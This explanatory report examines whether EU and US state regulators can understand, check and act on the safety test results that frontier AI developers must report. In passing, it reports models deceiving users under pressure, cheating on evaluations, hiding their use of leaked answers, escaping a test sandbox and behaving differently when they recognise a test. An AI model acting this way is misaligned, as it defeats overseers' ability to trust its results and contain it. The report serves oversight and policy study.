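# Can governments use the safety test results that AI developers must report?

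## What is a safety test report, and what counts as using one?

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them before release to find out, for example, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it deceives its users. For most of the industry's short history, each company decided what to say about the results. Laws in the European Union and several US states now require the largest developers (the companies that train the models, called "providers" in EU law) to tell government how they test and some of what they found. The laws apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. Each law defines these differently, usually by the computing power used in training.

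The EU, California, New York and Illinois have written such duties into law. The US federal government and the UK get similar information mostly by agreement with the developers. These arrangements are all recent. The EU's rules, for example, took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them only from August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

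### One test, from the model's answers to a government file

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. One of the simpler ones, MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge), measures honesty under pressure. The tester establishes what the model believes about a factual question, then pushes it to say otherwise. The pressure comes either in a user's message or in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a business gives a model before customers talk to it. A model that contradicts its own stated belief fails that item.

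Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran the public version of MASK on Claude Mythos 5.1. It reported the results in a system card, the public document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests at release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers 904 prompts. The raw record for each prompt contains the instructions, the model's written reasoning and its reply. In some of these transcripts, Mythos 5.1 wrote that the moon landing was fake or that aliens built the pyramids. In its reasoning, it recognised the claim as false but went along anyway, partly because of the instructions and partly because it considered the request "low-harm".

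Someone who read those transcripts could form their own view. They might decide that a model playing along with a silly conspiracy theory isn't very worrying, or they might look for cases where more was at stake.

The score allows neither, because it is the share of prompts on which the model stuck to its belief, with every failure counted equally. With 904 prompts, chance can also move the score by up to about three percentage points either way.

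Other tests lose more information at this stage, because a model may have passed by cheating, and the score alone doesn't show that. In November 2025 CAISI, the US Commerce Department unit that tests AI models (now named CAISSI), reviewed its own test logs. In one test, made up of hacking puzzles in which the model must find a secret string, OpenAI's GPT-5 had three times passed a puzzle by finding the answer in a write-up on the internet. In another, GPT-4o was supposed to make a server hang by exploiting a particular software flaw. It instead flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding, and the automatic grader accepted that. Successful cheating was fairly rare on most of the unit's tests, though attempts were much more common.

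Few people can go back to the transcripts because there are so many. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a case study in reading them systematically, covered 6,390 transcripts, many equivalent to dozens of pages of text. CAISI warned that reading transcripts by hand can take prohibitively long and that spot checks may miss rare behaviour, and it built an AI tool to search them.

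A score also depends on the software that runs the test. On a virology test in the same system card, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. Anthropic had recently updated that test, and the update reversed the ranking of two other models. The score of the earlier model Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55, while that of Claude Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59. Anthropic does not consider such gaps meaningful for the risk in question, which seems fair, but an official who saw only one set of scores could easily conclude that one model knew more virology than the other.

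Next, the card's executive summary puts the MASK score into words, stating that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, more often asserting things it knows to be false when it judges them harmless. This is a good summary because it keeps the explanation. But it leaves out the size of the drop and the fact that the finding rests on one test whose questions are public, so a model may have seen them in training.

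Developers also choose which results to mention in the summary. Anthropic ran another honesty test, in which the model received coding tasks whose solutions were in its files. Mythos 5.1 used a leaked answer without telling the user 70.1% of the time. Anthropic reported that figure deep inside a card of more than 200 pages and left it out of the executive summary. An automated audit in the same card found the model "somewhat more honest" than its predecessors. All three findings can be true because they measure different things, but an official who sees only one will get a one-sided view of the model's honesty.

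The last stage is the document that reaches an agency. It tends to cover risk as a whole and cite individual tests as evidence for a conclusion. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published with redactions, makes a series of numbered claims. One is that hidden and severe misalignment (roughly, a model pursuing aims its makers did not intend) is unlikely given the company's "alignment assessment". MASK is a test that belongs to that kind of assessment. By this point, a result about moon landings and system prompts is a small part of the support for one sub-claim, and the reader mainly sees the developer's verdict. A confidential filing can restore some of the missing detail, since the developer need not worry about competitors or criminals reading it. The Model Report that signatories of the EU Code of Practice send to the Commission's AI Office is confidential for this kind of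 reason. Whether a filing restores that detail depends on what the developer includes and what the agency asks for.

Outside testers are also partly subject to this filtering. The independent evaluator METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2, a later model, and drafted a summary for the model's system card. METR disclosed that Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR signed off on it. The observations dated from 23 September. When METR published them on 9 November, it referred readers to its newer assessment, which was based on much more internal information.

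Some tests don't produce a percentage, such as red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a model behave dangerously or break its safeguards. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by AISI, the UK government body that tests frontier models, describes two ways an expert can do this. The expert either walks the model through the known steps of, say, a crime, or gives it a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and sees how far it gets. Expert red-teaming is more thorough on what it examines than an automated test, but it costs more, covers less, and usually tries each scenario only once.

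It also leaves more to the judgement of whoever writes it up. When chemistry experts red-teamed Mythos 5.1, two rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, while a third found it a very weak assistant and gave it zero out of four. Anthropic reported the disagreement in the body of the card. The executive summary gives only the company's overall judgement on chemical and biological risk, which it holds "with some uncertainty".

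### Four kinds of information

So far this has all been about test results, and governments receive other things that people often lump together with them.

A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which risks it tests for, which results it considers dangerous, and how it responds to them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the twelve that companies had published by then. Nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger protection, and eight gave conditions for halting development. A framework contains no test results, but a result means little to an official who does not know which results the developer considers dangerous.

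Often the framework does not settle that either, because most thresholds are stated in words, not numbers. One of Anthropic's thresholds is whether a model can stand in for the scarce human experts a team would need to develop a novel biological weapon. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the company that Mythos 5.2 fell short of this, but complained that nobody could tell "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". He says companies gather a lot of data and then decide by intuition, usually well. That is some comfort to the public, but it leaves regulators with little they can hold a company to.

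Incident reports are notices that something has gone wrong. In California they go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). From January 2027, Cal OES must report to the legislature every year on the critical incidents it has reviewed, according to its *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. An event can be both an incident and a test result. While an outside partner was testing Mythos 5.1, the model exploited a weakness in its sandbox, the sealed-off environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the event low in severity and described it in the system card.

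Finally, some governments run their own tests. In 2026 AISI measured how often models cheated in its cybersecurity evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates, from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Government testers do not have to rely on a developer's account of its own product, and they can use secret knowledge of real threats, but they still need the developer's cooperation. AISI wants regular technical discussions with the company's testers and access to a version of the model without its safeguards. It also thought the science was too young for a test to certify a model as safe.

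### What "use" means here

A government can hold a report for years without using it. "Use" here means five things, and an agency can do some of them and fail at others.

1. **It receives the result.** A framework or an incident notice does not count, and neither does a bare assurance that testing took place.
2. **It understands the result.** Someone on the staff can explain what the test measured, what a worrying outcome would have looked like, and how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's full ability (the field calls this elicitation).
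3. **It checks the result.** The agency has some reason to believe it beyond the developer's word. It might read a sample of transcripts, repeat the test, or ask an outside tester who has done so.
4. **It decides something because of the result.** It might put a question to the developer, run a test of its own, warn another department or propose a rule.
5. **It has the power to act.** The law lets it do something about a developer that disagrees, such as demanding more information, imposing a fine or stopping a release.

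Even people who follow the field can find a safety test report hard to understand. The system card for Mythos 5.2 reports that the model scored 6 or more out of 10 for "evaluation awareness" on 43% of audit transcripts, which means roughly that it privately treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum writer cheema (2026) examined this figure and found it "surprisingly unclear" how common the behaviour was. cheema also found little in the card on how much the behaviour changed what the model did, which an official would need to know to judge how far to trust the rest of the audit.

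An agency that considers a test result and sensibly takes no action against the model has used the report, but to outsiders it looks the same as an agency that never read it. The clearest evidence of use is therefore a decision that would have been different without the report, though counting only such decisions will miss some real use.

### Why require reports at all

The usual argument for requiring reports is that developers know far more about their models than governments do. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), a paper with co-authors at Google DeepMind, called this an "information deficit". It gave the example of early drafts of the EU AI Act, which did not address the general-purpose models that the law now covers. The paper argues that policymakers cannot work out what their rules should aim at if they cannot see how a technology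 works and who uses it. This argument appeals to lawmakers who are wary of strict rules and want evidence first. Reporting may also give developers a reason to test more carefully, because they expect scrutiny.

Kolt and colleagues concede that requiring developers to disclose results may discourage some from testing rigorously, since they can avoid embarrassing results by not running the tests. Developers may also misreport results, by accident or on purpose, and a report that describes a dangerous ability in detail is a target for theft.

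The main doubt is whether the agencies that receive the reports can judge them and act on them, or will only file them. According to the paper, an agency needs secure systems, technical competence, independence, and the resources and legal authority to respond. The paper calls this combination a new "muscle" that governments will have to develop, and it lists weak capacity among the obstacles to the whole scheme.

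How well a government needs to understand and check the reports depends on what it uses them for. A legislature that wants to know over several years whether models are getting more dangerous can learn something from rough figures, even if a few are wrong. An agency that must judge one model, perhaps within weeks of its release, needs to understand and check that model's results. Reporting will also have the hoped-for effect on developers only if someone competent reads the reports, or if developers at least believe someone does. Without such a reader, reporting could even do some harm, because a developer whose model later caused damage could truthfully say that it had told the government.

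## What must developers tell the EU?

The EU's AI Act requires developers to send the European Commission two things unprompted: a notice that a very large model exists, and reports of serious incidents. Developers must also write up their test results and keep them on file, but the Act requires them to hand these over only on request. The Commission's AI Office still receives test results routinely because most leading developers have signed a voluntary Code of Practice, which commits them to sending a report on each new model around the time of its release.

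### What the Act itself requires

The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". These are, roughly, models so capable or so widely used that harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society could spread across the EU. Such risk is hard to measure, so the Act presumes it once training has used 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that training such a model cost tens of millions of euros.

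*Article 52*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting that threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers can know this before training ends because they allocate computing power in advance, according to a recital reprinted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The Commission may therefore hear of a model before there is a finished version to test. The notice only has to show that the model meets the threshold, so it amounts to a figure for computing power.

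A developer may argue in the same notice that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the full duties apply. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk when nobody has notified it of the model, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It must publish a list of the models with systemic risk.

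*Article 53* requires developers to keep a model's technical documentation up to date, including the testing process and "the results of its evaluation", so that they can provide it "upon request" to the AI Office and national authorities. *Annex XI* to the Act lists what the documentation must contain. For a model with systemic risk, it must have a detailed description of the evaluations, including their results, criteria, metrics and the method for finding their limitations, and a description of any red-teaming.

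An official with such a file would know a good deal about how the tests worked. But the annex requires only descriptions and results, so a developer could comply without including a single transcript. The Act also lets the Commission set measurement methods to make documentation "comparable and verifiable", but it singles out computing power and energy use, which are much easier to standardise than safety tests.

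*Article 55* of the Act requires developers of frontier models to evaluate them using standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including red-teaming, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. Developers must also protect the models from attackers and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Incident reporting is the only one of these duties that involves sending the Office anything, and the article gives no deadline in days.

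Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have longer to comply, generally until 2 August 2027, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog.

### What the Code of Practice adds

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turned these general duties into ten commitments. A signatory must first finalise a safety framework, within four weeks of the Article 52 notice and at least two weeks before release, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finalising it. The framework must include a forecast of when the company expects to build a model more dangerous than any it has now, and show who in the company is responsible for which risks. In October 2026 the EU published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret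 the requirement about responsibility, which had evidently caused some confusion.

Next comes the Model Report, which must contain:

- a description of the model, covering how the developer built it, what it can and tends to do, how people use it, which versions exist, and the principles it should follow, including the system prompt;
- the developer's reasons for judging the risks acceptable, the safety margin it allowed, the conditions under which those reasons would stop holding, and how it decided to go ahead;
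- the risks it identified and its estimates of them, comparing the model with safeguards in place and the model at its full ability;
- all evaluation results relevant to those risks, with the tasks, the scoring, the elicitation and any human scores for comparison;
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, plus any transcripts that materially affect the understanding of a risk;
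- the access and resources that the company's own testers and outside testers had;
- the safeguards against misuse and their limitations, and the security measures against theft of the model;
- a high-level account of how the developer plans to develop the model over the next six months, and how its later models may differ;
- available reports from outside testers and security reviewers, or an explanation of why no outsider tested the model;
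- anything about the model that changes the wider risk picture, such as a cheaper route to high capability, or written reasoning that people find harder to follow.

This demanding list addresses several of the problems that make a score hard to interpret on its own. For instance, an official who reads the elicitation section can ask whether the testers tried as hard as a criminal would. The Code requires testers to match the abilities of the people likely to misuse the model. It also suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

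Outside testing is also the default. A signatory can skip it if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has already been through the process, or if the signatory searches early and finds no qualified tester. If it finds no tester, it must account for the extra uncertainty when it assesses the risks.

Developers must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market, which could mean the same day. The Code does not give the Office time to read the report before release, and developers do not need approval to release the model.

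A signatory acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim version without delay. The interim version must give the reasons for going ahead and describe how the wider risks have changed, but it can leave out the evaluation results and the samples. The Office may therefore have to wait about three weeks after release for the evidence behind the developer's argument.

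The deadline depends on release, so a model that a company uses only internally does not trigger it. The Office might still learn something about such a model from the forward-looking part of another model's report, but only in general terms.

Developers must update a Model Report when they have reasonable grounds to think their case for the model's safety no longer holds. New tools, further training, a serious incident or a better testing method could be grounds. The Code allows a "reasonable" time for the update, but a developer who deliberately changes a model must finish it before putting the changed version on the market. Developers must also produce a fresh report on their most capable models at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed, a more capable model is less than a month away, or the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. They must send the Office each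 update within five business days of confirming it.

### Deadlines for incident reports

The Code also sets specific deadlines where the Act says "without undue delay". They run from when the developer learns that its model was involved, or reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm.

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
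| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The initial report covers what happened, who suffered harm, which model was involved, and what the developer has done or plans to do. Developers must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report must include an analysis of the root cause, with the model's inputs and outputs. The Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*.

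Near misses, where a serious incident could have happened but did not, have no reporting deadline of their own. They may give a developer grounds to update its Model Report, and patterns of near misses belong in the report on a related incident. So if a model gets out of its test environment and does no damage, the Office may hear about it late. The Office can also ask developers about such events. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

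### Who has signed, and what the others must show

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must send Model Reports to the Office like the others, but must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list either.

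A company that has not signed the Code still has every duty in the Act. It must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. The Act does not define these means or require them to include anything like a Model Report. The company could presumably explain its methods to the Commission and keep its test results on file until asked for them.

The Commission has tried to discourage developers from refusing to sign the Code. In its guidelines, it warns non-signatories to expect more requests for information and to give more detail, according to Christoph (2026) in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. It promises to focus enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code, which should mean less paperwork. The Commission must also take Code commitments into account when it sets a fine.

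The Code makes clear, though, that signing it does not prove compliance. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also says that signatories may need time to implement all of it.

### What the Commission can demand since August 2026

Until 2 August 2026, the AI Office could ask developers for things but had no formal way to make them answer.

*Article 91* lets the Commission demand the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 call for, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

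The Office can also test a model itself. Article 92 allows this when the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or when the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the scientific panel. The Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) defines this access broadly. It can extend to the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record the tests, a sensible precaution because a company that saw the questions could prepare its next model for them. Finding the experts may be harder, because the Commission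 must consider whether they have had contracts with any developer in the past 12 months, and Christoph notes that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models.

*Article 93* contains the strongest powers, but its wording is odd. The Commission may request that a developer comply with Article 53 and with Article 54, which covers developers' representatives in the EU. The text does not mention Article 55, which contains the duties to test models and reduce risks. The Commission may also request measures to reduce a risk if its own evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Read literally, an alarming Model Report would not be enough for the Commission to request stronger safeguards under this article, because the Office would first have to test the model.

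The same article lets the Commission restrict, withdraw or recall a model where "necessary and appropriate", without mentioning a prior evaluation. A court might well require one anyway, because it would be strange if the Commission could recall a model on evidence too weak to support a request for a new safeguard.

Despite this gap, the Commission can fine a developer directly for breaching Article 55. In urgent cases, the July regulation also lets it order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act. A Model Report could presumably supply the evidence for a fine or interim measures. A developer can also offer commitments during talks with the Office, and the Commission can then make them binding.

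*Article 101* lets the Commission fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the 3% at more than €9 billion. The same ceiling applies to developers that intentionally or negligently break the rules, withhold information, refuse access to a model, or ignore a measure under Article 93. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

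It is unclear whether the Commission can fine a developer for a misleading Model Report. Article 101 penalises misleading information in the same clause as failure to answer an Article 91 request, so the clause may not cover Model Reports, which developers submit without such a request. The Commission could argue that a misleading report breaches another duty in the Act, but that is less direct. It would be safer for the Office to request the important parts again under Article 91, because the Commission could then clearly fine a developer for misleading answers.

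### Talking first

The Office plans to talk with developers before using any of these powers. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls these "technical compliance dialogues" its "first tool of choice". In them, the Office assesses whether a developer is complying, clarifies questions, and supports the company's efforts to improve how it handles risks. The dialogues began in the year before the enforcement powers applied. The Commission said they would continue after August 2026 and perhaps intensify, with the formal powers kept in reserve for cases where the talks are not enough.

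The Act provides for a similar "structured dialogue", which the Office may open before it requests information, access or measures. In that dialogue, a developer can offer commitments that the Commission may make binding. The technical compliance dialogues are less structured. They started before the formal powers existed, so they seem to depend on developers' general duty to cooperate and their wish to stay on good terms with the regulator.

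Conversation is probably the best tool the Office has for understanding a test result. Its staff can ask the people who ran the test what a puzzling score means, how hard they pushed the model, and what they left out. A formal request is slower, and lawyers are likely to have reviewed the answer. But a company can explain away a result more easily in a meeting than in a signed document. Outsiders also cannot tell whether a change in a developer's practice came from these talks or would have happened anyway.

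### How much of this is evidence?

The Office mostly receives the developer's own account. The Article 52 notice contains no test results, and the framework describes what the developer intends to do. In the Model Report, the developer argues for releasing the model, and the risk estimates behind that argument can be as brief as the word "moderate", which the Code gives as an acceptable example.

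The evaluation results are more useful because they come with the method. But the developer only has to send results that are "relevant to understanding the systemic risks", and it is the first to decide which ones are. One developer might treat Mythos 5.1's undisclosed use of leaked answers as evidence about loss of control, while another might see it as a quirk of a coding test.

The closest thing to raw evidence is the set of five random samples from each evaluation. These should help an official understand the test by showing what it looked like, but they are much less useful for checking it. If a model misbehaves in 1% of the transcripts, five random samples have only about a 5% chance of including a case, and an official would need about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Cheating at the rates AISI measured in its cybersecurity tests would show up in five samples between a third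 and just over half of the time.

Under the Code, the Office can ask for a "sufficiently large number" of further samples. This may be the chapter's most useful provision for checking a result, but it only works if the Office asks. Signatories must also keep detailed evaluation records for at least ten years after release, which likewise help only if the Office asks for them. Developers must also make sure that others could reproduce their results. They can show this by giving the Office the test data and code, but the Code accepts other ways, such as peer review.

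Outside testers' reports are a partial check because the testers do not depend financially on the developer. A signatory must also give some independent evaluators free access after release, including to a version with the fewest safeguards, and must not retaliate if they publish their findings. But the developer chooses the testers, within the Code's criteria. The Office can get evidence selected without the developer's involvement only through an evaluation under Article 92.

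### Who decides what counts as dangerous

The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Each company defines its own "risk tiers" based mainly on what a model can do, explains why they are appropriate, and decides whether its model's risks are acceptable.

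This freedom has some limits. The tiers must be measurable, which should rule out the vaguest thresholds that companies have written in words, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The company must also leave a margin for error, for instance in case its tests failed to bring out everything the model can do.

Leaving the thresholds to developers has some advantages. Tests change quickly, so a number written into law in 2025 would probably be outdated by now, and the companies know their own tests best. But the Office then has no official limit to compare results with. If it thinks a threshold is too high, it has to argue that the company's framework is inadequate, which is harder than showing that a model has crossed an official limit. Two companies could also get the same score on the same test and draw opposite conclusions, both in line with their frameworks.

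The Office is at least well placed to notice, because it has every signatory's unredacted framework. It should also get full Model Reports, except where a national security law that applies to the developer requires cuts. That exception could matter for American companies, since tests related to nuclear or biological weapons are among the most likely to involve classified material.

Hardly anyone outside the Office can compare a developer's public system card with what the company told the Office. The Act's confidentiality rules cover what developers submit, including trade secrets, and also bind experts who work for the Commission. Signatories publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove commercially sensitive details and anything that would weaken their safeguards. Some of this secrecy is clearly justified,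 but it prevents researchers who doubt a system card from checking it against the developer's submission.

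## What do California, New York and Illinois receive?

In the EU, a regulator receives detailed test results and the public sees a summary at most. California requires developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments, but the law gives the state no right to a fuller version. The state does confidentially receive notices of serious incidents, and summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally. New York and Illinois have passed laws modelled on California's, and most of their provisions take effect in January 2027.

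### Which developers California's law covers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The count includes any later training that a developer adds to an existing model, so a company cannot stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages.

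A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large developers have duties that involve test results. A start-up with a very large model but little revenue would still have to report incidents and publish some basic facts about the model.

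Computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do. A company that finds a more efficient way to train could build a very capable model below SB 53's computing threshold, and the law would not require a report on it, even if the company's other models were covered. The law partly accounts for this by requiring California's Department of Technology to advise the legislature, by January 2027 and every year after that, on whether to update the definitions.

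### What developers must publish

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, so the state can enforce what used to be a voluntary policy. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, assesses models against them, uses outside assessors, protects model weights from theft, and manages the risk that a model will get around oversight inside the company. If the company materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change.

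When a developer releases a new frontier model, or a substantially modified one, it must also publish a "transparency report". For smaller developers this covers little more than the release date, the languages, the intended uses and a way to get in touch. Large developers must add summaries of four things:

- the assessments of catastrophic risk that they carried out under their framework;
- the results of those assessments;
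- the extent to which outside evaluators were involved;
- any other steps they took to follow the framework.

A system card can serve as the transparency report, so a company that already publishes one does not need to write a separate document.

Developers may black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years. SB 53 doesn't expressly give Cal OES the right to see the full text, though the Attorney General could presumably obtain it in a lawsuit.

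### What Cal OES receives in confidence

A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. If such a model evaded its developer's control, the damage could start inside the company. SB 53 therefore requires large developers to send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use. Summaries are due every three months by default, but a developer can choose another "reasonable schedule" without the agency's consent by telling Cal OES in writing.

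California goes further than the EU's Code of Practice, which ties Model Reports to release, because Cal OES could learn about the risks of a model that the public has never heard of. But the law does not specify what a summary must contain or how thorough the underlying assessment must be. A company that commits to one internal review a year in its framework might have nothing to summarise in the other three quarters.

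Only Cal OES staff with a specific need to know may see these summaries. California's public records law does not apply to the summaries, incident reports or whistleblower reports. The legislature reasoned that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident, which is a reasonable concern for a document that might describe an unpatched weakness.

California's rules on sharing are harder to defend. Cal OES and the Attorney General may pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, but the clause that allows this does not mention the internal-use summaries. It is therefore unclear whether Cal OES staff could show the testers at CAISI a summary they could not interpret themselves. New York's law explicitly allows its agency to share both incident reports and summaries.

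### What counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" as any of these events:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

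"Catastrophic risk" has its own definition. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of the following:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
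- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in similar form, and a fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

This threshold is high. If thieves stole the weights of the world's most capable model and nobody was hurt, the developer would probably not have to report it, whereas the EU Code would call for a report within five days. The developer would probably also not have to report a model that escaped and did $900 million of damage without injuring anyone. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the July 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing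 AI models, did not meet the threshold.

Deception of the developer is the only one of the four events that requires no actual harm, so it is the one testing is most likely to reveal. But if a developer tests whether a model will disable its monitoring and lie about it, and the model does, the developer does not have to report it, because the test was designed to elicit the behaviour. This exception at least avoids discouraging such tests. If the model did the same thing during an ordinary coding test, the developer might have to report it, but only if the event demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The developer makes that judgement first, and if it decides the event did not demonstrate such a risk, Cal OES is unlikely to hear of it.

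Developers have 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police and not Cal OES. The reporting form must ask for four items:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a "short and plain statement" describing it;
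- whether it was associated with internal use of a model.

An official cannot learn from any of these what the company's tests had shown beforehand, which safeguards failed, or whether the same thing could soon happen again. A developer may amend its report when it learns more, but is not required to. Signatories of the EU Code, by contrast, must give the AI Office a final report on the root cause.

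A large developer that breaks the law faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. Violations include failing to publish or send a required document, failing to report an incident, breaking the company's own framework, and making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the biggest developers it is negligible. The EU's maximum is at least 3%. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, although they must also report incidents.

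### How little a compliant report could contain

SB 53 requires four summaries but sets no minimum level of detail. A large developer that wanted to publish as little as possible about its results could write that it had assessed the model for help with biological weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and loss of control, that the model reached none of the company's thresholds, and that an outside firm took part in the biological assessment. With a line about other steps taken under the framework, this would touch on all four summaries. No court has ruled on whether so little detail is enough.

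An official could not tell from this which tests the company ran, how the model scored, or whether it missed a threshold by a little or a lot. The report would also leave out transcripts, how testers elicited the model's capabilities, any human scores for comparison, what the outside firm could access, and whether that firm agreed with the conclusion. Results like Mythos 5.1's score for honesty under pressure could be missing because the law only requires companies to report on catastrophic risk as assessed under their own frameworks.

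A confidential summary of internal-use risks could be even less detailed. Companies know that researchers and journalists will examine a system card closely, whereas only a few people at Cal OES will read the summary.

Some developers, including Anthropic, publish far more than this, largely by choice. SB 53 encourages disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice but does not require them, so the legal minimum will matter most if a company decides to publish less.

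SB 53 does help outsiders in one way, by letting them compare a company's published promises with what it publishes later. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so for its latest models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The group did not need confidential documents to make this allegation. Unfortunately, such comparisons also give companies a reason to promise less in their frameworks.

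### What is known about the first year

Cal OES does not appear to have published how many reports it has received. Its page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, under the state's Cybersecurity Integration Center, links to a secure portal for reporting critical safety incidents and submitting periodic summaries of internal-use risk. Members of the public can also report incidents, but Cal OES only has to review the reports from developers. The agency does not describe on the page what developers have sent or what its staff concluded from it.

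The first official information should come from Cal OES's annual report to the legislature and the governor, due from January 2027. The report will present incidents in anonymised, aggregated form. It does not have to cover the internal-use summaries, so the public may never learn even how many of these summaries arrived. The Attorney General must produce a similar report on whistleblowers.

The incident report may not reveal much either. Few companies are large enough to be covered, so Cal OES may have to be vague to keep them anonymous. Because the definition of an incident is so narrow, the number reported could well be zero. That could mean nothing serious happened, or that developers looked at several worrying events and decided none qualified.

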